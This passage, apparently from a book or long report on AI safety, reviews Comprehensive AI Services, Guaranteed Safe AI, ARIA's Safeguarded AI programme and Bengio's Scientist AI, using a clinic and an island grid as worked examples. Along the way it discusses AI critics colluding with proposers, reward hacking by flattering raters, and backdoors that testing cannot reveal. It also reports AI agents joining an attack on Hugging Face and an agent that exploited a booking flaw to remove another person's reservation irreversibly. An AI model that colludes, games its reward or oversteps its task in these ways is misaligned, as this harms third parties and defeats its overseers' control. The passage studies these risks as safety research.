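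The arrangement fails if the critics cooperate with the proposers. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this fairly easily. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that meet repeatedly and can observe one another's actions, so designers can use many systems with different training, different information and opposed tasks. Collusion becomes harder still if the systems keep no memory between jobs and one honest critic is enough to expose a bad design. Many of these conditions are easy to arrange, but different training is expensive, since it may mean developing several capable models where one would do.

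### Whether agents outcompete tools

Long before Drexler's report, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would do the same calculation and then act on the result itself.

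The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people are slow. If human review takes up a share *h* of a process and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can never become more than twice as fast, while firms that remove the overseer have no such limit.

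People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where humans team up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

Drexler answers that speed matters much more in some decisions than in others. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or making a trade, but to keep strategic ones. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose among them without giving up much.

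The clinic shows how the two arguments fit together. Say the project takes 400 days, with 300 for construction, 90 for design and 10 for human review. If AI reduces the design time to almost nothing, the project takes 310 days with the review and 300 without it. The review adds about 3% to the time, a delay the town would probably accept to avoid a dangerous building. In high-frequency trading, the same kind of review would make the business impossible. The chess example is also less worrying here, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, whereas choosing a clinic involves judgements about what the town wants. But the review adds so little only if automation stops at the design. If robots could build the clinic in a day, the ten days of review would take up most of the project and be much harder to justify.

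Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think, and when to consult a database or run an experiment. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting does not help, and it covers only performance, not how anyone would establish that the agent is safe.

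Much of Gwern's argument is compatible with CAIS. A bounded service can make several of the choices on his list, such as which part of a sentence to concentrate on while translating it, because they happen inside a computation. Drexler's scheme also allows services that act in the world, as long as their tasks have limits. Gwern's case is strong against Karnofsky's proposal, in which AI only gives advice, but weaker against a world of bounded agents.

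It does show that the boundary will be under constant pressure. *Tools want to become agents* describes one way this could happen even without competition. Someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. In the clinic example, the presenter might correctly report that costs would fall if the design services could order materials themselves.

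AI companies have since moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes this to customer demand for systems that act. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. If this is right, developers have to keep a service bounded through its permissions and the structure around it, not just by calling it a tool.

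### Tasks that resist division

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler several times, accepts more of it than Gwern does. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds one system that can do everything. His doubts are about what comes afterwards. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones, though easier to make safe, are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

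His example is the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on years of background knowledge. He could not see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Designing the clinic would raise the same problem if a good architect's sense of the whole building influenced every small decision. A written list of requirements would lose some of that sense, and the loss would be part of the safety tax.

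Ngo claims that parts with roles and connections people can understand will perform worse than parts that training has arranged freely, not that advanced AI will lack parts. This weakens some of Drexler's evidence. Drexler cites a translation network in which thousands of small "experts" came to specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. The network shows that specialisation can make a system more efficient. But it is still monolithic in the sense used here, because nobody wrote down what each expert was for, so an inspector would have nothing to check the experts against.

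Another difficulty is coordinating the services. A coordinator that can combine them for any task would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler would presumably divide the coordinator into bounded services too. He argues, for example, that managing a chemical plant requires only a little of what its chemists and accountants know. Ngo thinks the real disagreement is about how well such a divided coordinator would compete, and neither he nor Drexler had measurements to settle it.

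The two agree that there is a danger of a company's AI services merging into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. This might happen if the chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one service or the work of another, since the company would then have little reason to keep the executive. Drexler told Ngo that he considers this threat more relevant than others.

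They also agree that CAIS would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous agent. Drexler writes that advanced services would make it easier to build one, and that somebody probably will unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have AI services that can detect and contain such agents. Ngo doubts that the world will coordinate well enough. The risk depends largely on which services arrive first. Finding flaws in software is a narrow technical problem, while helping governments agree on policy requires broad judgement, so the dangerous services could easily come before the protective ones. Deliberately changing that order would be differential technological development. CAIS therefore seems to need some help from capability control, at least to restrict the most dangerous services and the agents that people could build with them.

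### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose the clinic project uses ten services, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten work is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990.

About one project in 100 therefore goes wrong somewhere. With 100 services, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.905, so almost one project in ten goes wrong even though each service is very reliable.

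The calculation fails if the ten services are one base model with ten sets of instructions. In the extreme case they all fail on the same projects, and the whole chain works 99.9% of the time. That is an improvement for a simple chain, but the critics are there to catch other services' failures, and they can't do so if they fail at the same time.

Suppose a proposer puts a dangerous flaw in one design in 1,000, and a critic misses one flaw in 100. If these errors are independent, a dangerous design gets through once in 100,000 projects. Now suppose half of the proposer's flaws come from a false belief about concrete that both services inherited from their base model. The critic misses all of those, along with one in 100 of the rest. A dangerous design now gets through about once in 2,000 projects, 50 times as often. Tests using other kinds of planted flaws would still show the critic catching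 99 in 100.

Drexler's own list of conditions for collusion includes similarity among the systems, shared histories and shared objectives. Many copies of one model working on one task meet all three. Such systems have already cooperated, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Independent services can also do harm when every one of them works. Suppose the town asks for low running costs, and the specifier turns this into a target for energy use, which the proposers meet by reducing the ventilation. The simulators correctly predict the energy savings, the critics confirm that the design meets every requirement, and the presenter truthfully reports that it is cheap to run. Infections then spread among the clinic's patients, because the specifier could draw requirements only from the brief and the building code, and neither covered infection.

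Testing the services one at a time would never reveal this. Even with CAIS, someone has to analyse the hazards of the whole clinic, as system-safety engineers do. CAIS makes that analysis easier than it would be for a single model, because people can read the requirements and the messages between services.

### The forecast and what happened

In January 2019, Drexler wrote of AI systems that "generality is a challenge, not a default". A month later, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model in the series that led to Astra. Within a few years, general-purpose models had become the usual starting point for AI products. Developers now adapt one large model to translation, programming or medical questions through further training and written instructions.

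*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, identifies this as the main gap in the report. Its author had the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant that. One commenter on the post went further and argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a single entity.

Drexler reviewed his forecasts the same year in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He still thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, but he conceded that a single technology was providing many services he had expected to come from specialised systems. He also thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing broad abilities into one agent would be needlessly complicated. General agents, he acknowledged, might be easier to build than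 he had thought. He found it "far from reassuring" that a model which can imitate many kinds of people could easily act out the worst of them.

Other parts of the forecast were more accurate. Developers mostly separate training from use, and they use AI to build AI, for example by having language models write training data for other language models. They have also built more elaborate systems around the models, such as Astra's filters and monitors, and Codex, which gives OpenAI's models tools and permissions. The agents that companies sell today are systems of this kind, with a general model at the centre.

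This is a mixed result for safety. Permissions, filters and records of messages between components give people places to check and intervene, as Drexler hoped. But he also expected developers to naturally produce diverse and independent systems, and the economics now favour reusing the same large model, because pretraining a second frontier model costs far more than writing a second set of instructions for the first.

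### Open agencies

Drexler responded to these changes with the open agency model. An open agency is an organisation of AI systems with fairly stable roles, in which some propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out the steps people have approved. Under CAIS, clients would instead call on a loose pool of services for any task. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler says the open agency's lasting patterns of delegation are closer to how developers now use language models. He expects the most versatile services to interpret what people want and direct other models, so that the whole eventually looks much like a single helpful agent from the outside. People could still inspect, monitor and upgrade the parts.

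Under Comprehensive AI Services, the systems in different roles may all begin with the same general technology. Developers can make them differ through further training and instructions, and can decide which ones may communicate or keep a memory. CaMeL, for example, separates the model that plans a task from the model that reads untrusted text, and enforces the separation with conventional software. Restrictions on which systems may communicate hold even if the models are identical. Different instructions are a weaker protection, because the models keep any false beliefs they share.

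Developers can make the checks more independent by using a different kind of method for them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has long argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and representations that people can read. Drexler's report surveys many such combinations. In programs that play Go, neural networks suggest promising moves and a conventional search procedure explores them. In automated theorem proving, a network can suggest which known results to use, and a conventional program checks every step of the proof.

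The clinic could be designed in the same way, with a large general model proposing designs and ordinary engineering software calculating the stresses from the laws of mechanics. That software is not trained on the model's data, so it would not repeat the error about concrete if its engineers had entered the correct strength. It would not help with the ventilation unless someone had thought to write a requirement for it.

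## Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The clinic's engineering software checks a design using a description of how buildings behave and a limit on the stress each beam may carry. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed checking AI systems in a similar way, but with a mathematical proof instead of an ordinary calculation. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), uses the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that give a system a quantitative guarantee of safety.

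They argue that testing can't provide this. In the extreme case, an attacker could plant a behaviour in a model that no amount of testing would reveal without the secret trigger. They compare AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

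Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The world model is necessary because whether an output is harmful often depends on its effects. A rule about outputs could forbid an AI system from sending the command "close valve 7", but whether closing the valve would hurt anyone depends on the rest of the plant.

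Formally, a policy *π* is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. For each state of the world and each action, the world model *m* gives the possible next states and observations. The specification *ψ* assigns each pair (*π*, *m*) a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates *ψ*(*π*, *m*), and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate over how much risk to permit.

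A world model can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is Bayesian when people can assign probabilities to the possibilities, such as a 5% chance of a storm tomorrow. It is Knightian when they can only list the possibilities, such as the moves a competitor might make, so the proof has to hold for all of them.

The AI system can be opaque, provided the verifier can establish limits on what the system does or check each action before it takes effect. People have to understand the world model instead, which may be easier. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that in some fields the world model could be harder to understand than the AI system.

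### From no assurance to a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the many ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
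| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The impressions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A trained generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
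| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | Formal rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | An automated search for failures that sees only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit in full | An automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
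| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but with the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proven bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The best option on this scale is to use no world model, which works if a property holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might manage this for a sensor but not for anything social.

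Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 9 is nearly as good as level 10 for a formal proof, because people do not have to read the proof themselves. They only have to trust a checking program of a few hundred lines, which can confirm each step.

The specification gets harder to write as the AI system's job gets broader. A speed limit for a delivery robot is easy to specify, but "never give harmful advice" is very hard because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a powerful system may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

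Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a chosen default and some alternative would have caused a better one. Suppose a drug leaves a patient at 0.4 on a 0-to-1 health scale, the default is 0.6, and another available drug would have led to 0.7. Prescribing the first drug harmed the patient, but it would not have counted as harm if the default were 0.3. The definition makes what counts as harm precise, but someone still has to choose the scale and the default.

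A strong verifier does not compensate for a weak world model, because a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator would show only that the AI system behaves safely inside a simulator that nobody understands.

### A battery on an island grid

Controlling an electricity grid is a good test for the approach, because the job has clear limits and mistakes are expensive. Operators have to keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment, which cost £7 billion in Britain over 2022/3, according to the public research funder ARIA (2024). Software that learns could help by coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. But *ARIA SAGEflex*, a research project on such software, reports that the industry can't adopt it because it lacks safety guarantees.

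A much simpler, invented example is an island power grid that runs at 50 Hz. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation. Once a second, a small neural network reads the frequency and decides how much power a battery should supply or absorb, up to 20 megawatts (MW).

The specification is that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. For the world model, let *x* be the deviation from 50 Hz, *u* the power the battery supplies in MW (negative when it absorbs power), and *w* the imbalance from everything else on the island. One second later, the deviation is

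*x* + 0.01(*u* + *w*).

The model includes no probabilities for *w*, which can take any value from −15 to 15 MW and change every second in the worst possible way.

The verifier has to show that a deviation within 0.5 Hz is still within 0.5 Hz a second later. On the high side, the worst case is *w* = 15, so the network must always choose a *u* for which *x* + 0.01*u* + 0.15 ≤ 0.5. This simplifies to

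*u* ≤ 35 − 100*x*.

The battery must therefore absorb at least 5 MW at 50.4 Hz and at least 15 MW at 50.5 Hz. A mirror-image condition applies at low frequencies. If the grid starts within the frequency limits and the network always meets both conditions, the frequency in this model can never leave those limits.

The verifier divides the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz into 1,000 strips so that it can cover every frequency. Testing individual frequencies, even a million of them, could miss a bad one between two of them. For each strip, the verifier follows the highest and lowest possible values through the network's layers to calculate limits on the output. Between 50.400 and 50.401 Hz, for example, the battery must absorb at least 5.1 MW. If the calculated limits are 7 and 8 MW, the strip passes because the battery absorbs enough power at every frequency in it. The certificate is the list of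 strips with their limits, and a short program can recheck it. If a strip fails, the engineers can retrain the network, or try narrower strips in case the calculated limits were too loose.

This method quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. With ten measurements instead of one, dividing each into 1,000 strips would produce 10³⁰ boxes to check. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, therefore favours neural certificates. Developers train a neural network to find a mathematical function whose existence proves the property, and a small trusted program checks that the function is valid.

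One kind of certificate works like a danger score, *V*. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next. Together, these conditions imply that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is no higher than the starting value of *V*. If *V* starts at 0.00001, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000. The checker only has to confirm the three conditions, so *V* can come from any system, even an untrusted one. For large systems, even this check can be difficult, though it is much easier than finding *V*.

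### When the model is wrong

A certificate proves something only about the world model. Suppose manufacturers programmed all the island's solar panels to switch off and stay off if the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz, and nobody told the grid's engineers. If the grid lost 30 MW at once, the battery could replace only 20 MW, and the frequency would leave the permitted range in under ten seconds. The proof would contain no error, but its assumption that *w* never goes below −15 would be false.

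Let *e* be the proven limit on the probability of failure if the model is adequate, and *q* the probability that the model is materially wrong. Then

P(failure) = P(failure | model adequate) × (1 − *q*) + P(failure | model wrong) × *q* ≤ *e* + *q*.

With *e* at 1 in 100,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the total risk could be as high as 0.01001. A proof ten times as strong would reduce this only to 0.010001, while halving *q* would reduce it to 0.00501. Once a proof is reasonably strong, further effort should therefore go into improving the model.

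Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for errors that build up over time. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million and each step is an hour, the probability of staying safe for a year is at least 99.1%. They also propose approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again with fresh data, and this calculation is a good reason to do so.

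The sum *e* + *q* is an upper limit on the risk. If a wrong model leads to an accident only one time in ten, the risk in the example is about 1 in 1,000. A monitor can lower it further by handing control to a simpler backup when it detects something the model rules out, such as an imbalance of 20 MW. The backup is necessary because switching off is not always safe. For example, a self-driving car is in more danger if its controller shuts down on a motorway.

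Nobody can prove a value for *q*, because it concerns how well the mathematics matches the world. People have to estimate it from experience with similar models. A guarantee of this kind still depends on judgement, as the case for releasing Astra did. Its advantage is that engineers can read the assumptions, and someone who knows about solar panels can point out the false one.

### Cells, people and the limits of modelling

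Some critics doubt that anyone could build an adequate world model for the harms that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with a perfect model of physical laws, researchers could not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on what human cells contain and how they are arranged, which researchers must learn from observation.

Problems that sound alike can differ greatly in difficulty. A machine that makes DNA could come with a proof that it will never produce any sequence on a fixed list, because the proof only has to compare strings of letters. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of how it behaves in a living body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both among its applications, but only the first is close to ordinary software verification.

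People are even harder to model than cells. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) objects that most proposals concentrate on the physical world, while the unforeseen effects of AI also fall on people and society. A model meant to veto harmful outputs would have to predict those effects too, which means representing what people know, believe and want.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not predict exactly what people will do. It can include a range of behaviours, and the proof must then hold for all of them. The island model, for example, allows for any pattern of changes in customer demand, as long as the total imbalance stays within 15 MW. This works well when the possible harm has a simple physical limit, but the wider the range of behaviour, the harder it is to prove anything useful. If the imbalance could reach 25 MW, no controller could guarantee safety with a 20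 MW battery. For a chatbot, the range would have to include people who misunderstand its advice, and it could be hard for the chatbot to say anything useful that is safe for all of them.

They also reply more broadly that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world fairly well, so accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

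The first part is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI system could succeed with a model that covers only its own plan. In the same way, a burglar needs only one route into a building, while a guard has to consider every route. The system's model might also be another neural network, which people could not audit. The second part is more convincing, since an engineer who relies on testing also makes assumptions about the solar panels and may never write them down. But this doesn't show that people can write an adequate model for every job they want to give to AI. Where they can't, they have to either accept weaker assurance or not use the system for that job.

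Worden also goes too far when he claims that nobody can deduce any general property of a large neural network. His reason is that a complete theory of such a network would be little more than a list of billions of connection strengths. Methods like the one in the island example prove properties of small networks over whole ranges of inputs. His pessimism is more reasonable for very large networks, but Guaranteed Safe AI can avoid the problem by checking a network's proposals one at a time.

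### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. *Provably Safe Systems* calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in its subtitle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan as extending proof down to the hardware. Simple components such as sensors and memory chips would come with proofs based on physics, and engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the components.

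The plan starts with hardware because attackers have exploited the physical properties of machines to break into software that had valid proofs. A proof about a program normally depends on memory keeping what the program puts there, but in some memory chips, rapidly reading one part can change the data stored next to it.

The plan also includes AI chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a certain time or can be switched off remotely. Another suggestion is to replace a trained network with ordinary code. An AI system would work out what the network has learned and write it as a program that a verifier can check.

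These proposals could be valuable even if nobody ever proves a general-purpose model safe, because safety by design can support capability control. Proof that a data centre stays within a limit on computing power would make an agreement to slow AI development easier to enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which governments could ratify only because each side could verify what the other was doing.

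The claim that this is the only path is much harder to defend, because it would require showing that every alternative fails, including ones nobody has invented. The 2024 paper is more cautious. It recommends a range of methods, including tests that need few resources, and acknowledges that Guaranteed Safe AI may not be the only source of quantitative guarantees. For example, researchers might make a trained system's decision rules readable and prove properties of them without a separate world model.

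### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its director. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

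ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) suggested grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as areas for demonstrating the approach. A success was supposed to convince researchers that AI with quantitative guarantees can deliver important superhuman abilities, and to make society more resilient to AI systems without them.

The programme had three technical areas. The first would produce mathematical languages and tools for world models, specifications and certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) advertised up to £3.5 million for the first year of the theory work, split among 10 to 16 awards. In the second area, one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. Teams in the third would apply the results to real systems.

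In 2025 ARIA cancelled the second area shortly before applications closed and redirected the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop many of the required skills anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every applicant.

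In the third area, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA changed the plan because it depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers that events have ruled this out. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely.

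Both changes support the common objection that designs with strong guarantees take too long. Capabilities grew faster than the programme's planners assumed, and developers released powerful systems before the gatekeeper existed. Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, seems to share this worry. In January 2026, he said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He thought people might still have time to control and reduce the damage.

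The current plan, from May 2026, has two parts. The first is a free set of tools that lets large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs under human supervision. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the idea behind most business databases. The second part is applications. By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

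ARIA is also accepting further proposals for security software. Teams must state what kinds of attack they assume, provide machine-checked proofs of the key security properties, and let a separate group try to break the software. A successful attack on a program with a valid proof reveals something the model left out, and so gives some evidence about *q*.

Earlier work gives some reason for optimism about this narrower goal. HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, built software components with formal proofs and installed them on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the system.

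ARIA's results are still mostly groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies to test applications. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some theory projects have closed and others continue, including one at the University of Birmingham on certificates similar to the danger score *V*. Grid balancing is still on ARIA's list of possible demonstrations. The programme is due to end in 2027.

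### Whether cheap proofs are enough

AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, which could remove the main constraint on HACMS, the human labour of writing proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would have little information about the outside world.

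The checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but it cannot determine whether that statement is the right one to prove. Suppose a programmer wants software to sort a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

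How much AI provers help therefore depends on how much of the work is proof. A secure firewall, for example, might take 100 weeks, with 80 for the proof and 20 for deciding what the firewall must do and which attacks it must resist. If AI cuts the proof to almost no time, the project takes about 20 weeks. For a national grid, the proportions might be reversed, with 80 weeks of modelling and 20 of proof. Faster proofs would then save only about 20 weeks, and they would reduce *e* but leave *q* unchanged. This makes ARIA's move towards cybersecurity sensible, since a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a grid's or a person's.

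Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore studies how people can use AI to help write and audit them. Easier proofs could also lower the safety tax. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and methods exist, developers could reuse them to verify each new system at much lower cost, whereas they would have to pay for thorough testing every time.

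AI can help improve specifications by finding cases where two versions disagree. On the island, one version might require only a stable frequency, while another also protects the hospital's power supply. An AI system could point out that a backup controller might satisfy the first version by cutting off the hospital, and the engineers would probably then choose the second. But, as with the clinic's ventilation, a person or system first has to think of including the hospital.

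## Scientist AI, a predictor built to have no goals

Guaranteed Safe AI relies on people to write or audit a model of the world. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write that proposal, also wants to build a system that learns such a model from data and uses it only to estimate probabilities. He calls it Scientist AI. It would have no goals, so people could use it to check an AI agent's plans without worrying that the checker had plans of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

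### Understanding without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger of AI agents to two parts of current training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive each other. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, so it may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended, such as flattering the people who rate it.

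The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A chemist could ask how likely a compound is to be toxic, or which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. Karnofsky's tool AI was also meant to advise and leave action to people, but Scientist AI adds a training method intended to stop goals from forming.

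The 2025 paper contains no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues supply the mathematics for the central component, which they call the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

### Recording who said what

Before training, software would turn every document into true statements. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record that the website said this in 2025, but would not include the false claim itself as a fact. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results would count as facts. Everything else would be a communication act, a record that somebody said something.

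Whenever the data contain a claim, training must also consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the product is a pump, and the other evidence makes it 90% likely to be safe. The company would certainly call a safe pump safe, but it would also say this about 95% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the company's statement raises the probability that the pump is safe only to 90.5%. Then a laboratory reports a fault. If laboratories report faults in 80% of unsafe pumps and 2% of safe ones, the probability falls to about 19%. A model that imitates text could learn to write good brochures for the pump without making this calculation.

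The conversion software does not exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues state what it must do without giving a finished algorithm. They also have to assume that the Predictor will learn the difference between "this is true" and "people would say this is true", even though nearly all its data outside mathematics and science would be communication acts. They argue that one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages, so a model that represents the fact can describe the data more compactly. But a widespread false belief can explain the same statements, so the argument is weakest where most people are wrong and nobody has taken measurements.

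### Training toward a posterior

The Predictor takes a question about whether *y* is true, given *x*, and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *D*ₙ is the set of *n* training records. *P*₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every theory before the data arrive and is meant to favour theories with short descriptions. The posterior comes from the same kind of update as in the pump example, applied to every theory at once.

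No computer could carry out that update exactly, so training adjusts a neural network to reduce a loss, a measure of error that is zero only if the network matches the posterior on every question. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability and uses the statements to improve its answer. People can read them afterwards.

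Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on the effects an answer would have. An honest answer can still be wrong. A posterior based on medical records from before anyone had linked asbestos to cancer would have implied that asbestos was fairly safe. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, but only better data can correct an error in the posterior.

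### No reward for the effects of a prediction

Some predictions affect whether they come true. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a developer tries several versions of the system and keeps the one whose forecasts come true most often, that version could be one whose forecasts cause bank failures, even though the developer wanted only accuracy.

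Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to the effects of releasing its answers. They must choose between saved versions using fixed data. If the bank does fail, they can add that fact to the data for a later training run, as they would any other observation. Companies would find this rule demanding, because they could not select versions by how well they please customers.

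The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. Say the bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 10%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is higher. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be correct once published. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, has to choose between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the less harmful one. People can inspect that rule, whereas they could not easily find a preference hidden in the network's weights.

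The formal version of the condition requires training to work the same way if someone swaps futures that the prior does not distinguish. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves left or right at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. The condition rules out forecasts that steer the number towards 5, because they treat left and right differently, but it allows forecasts that steer it towards 0, which are symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to tell from a Predictor's behaviour whether its training met the condition.

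### Blocking actions above a threshold

Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. When he told it to reverse this, it could not.

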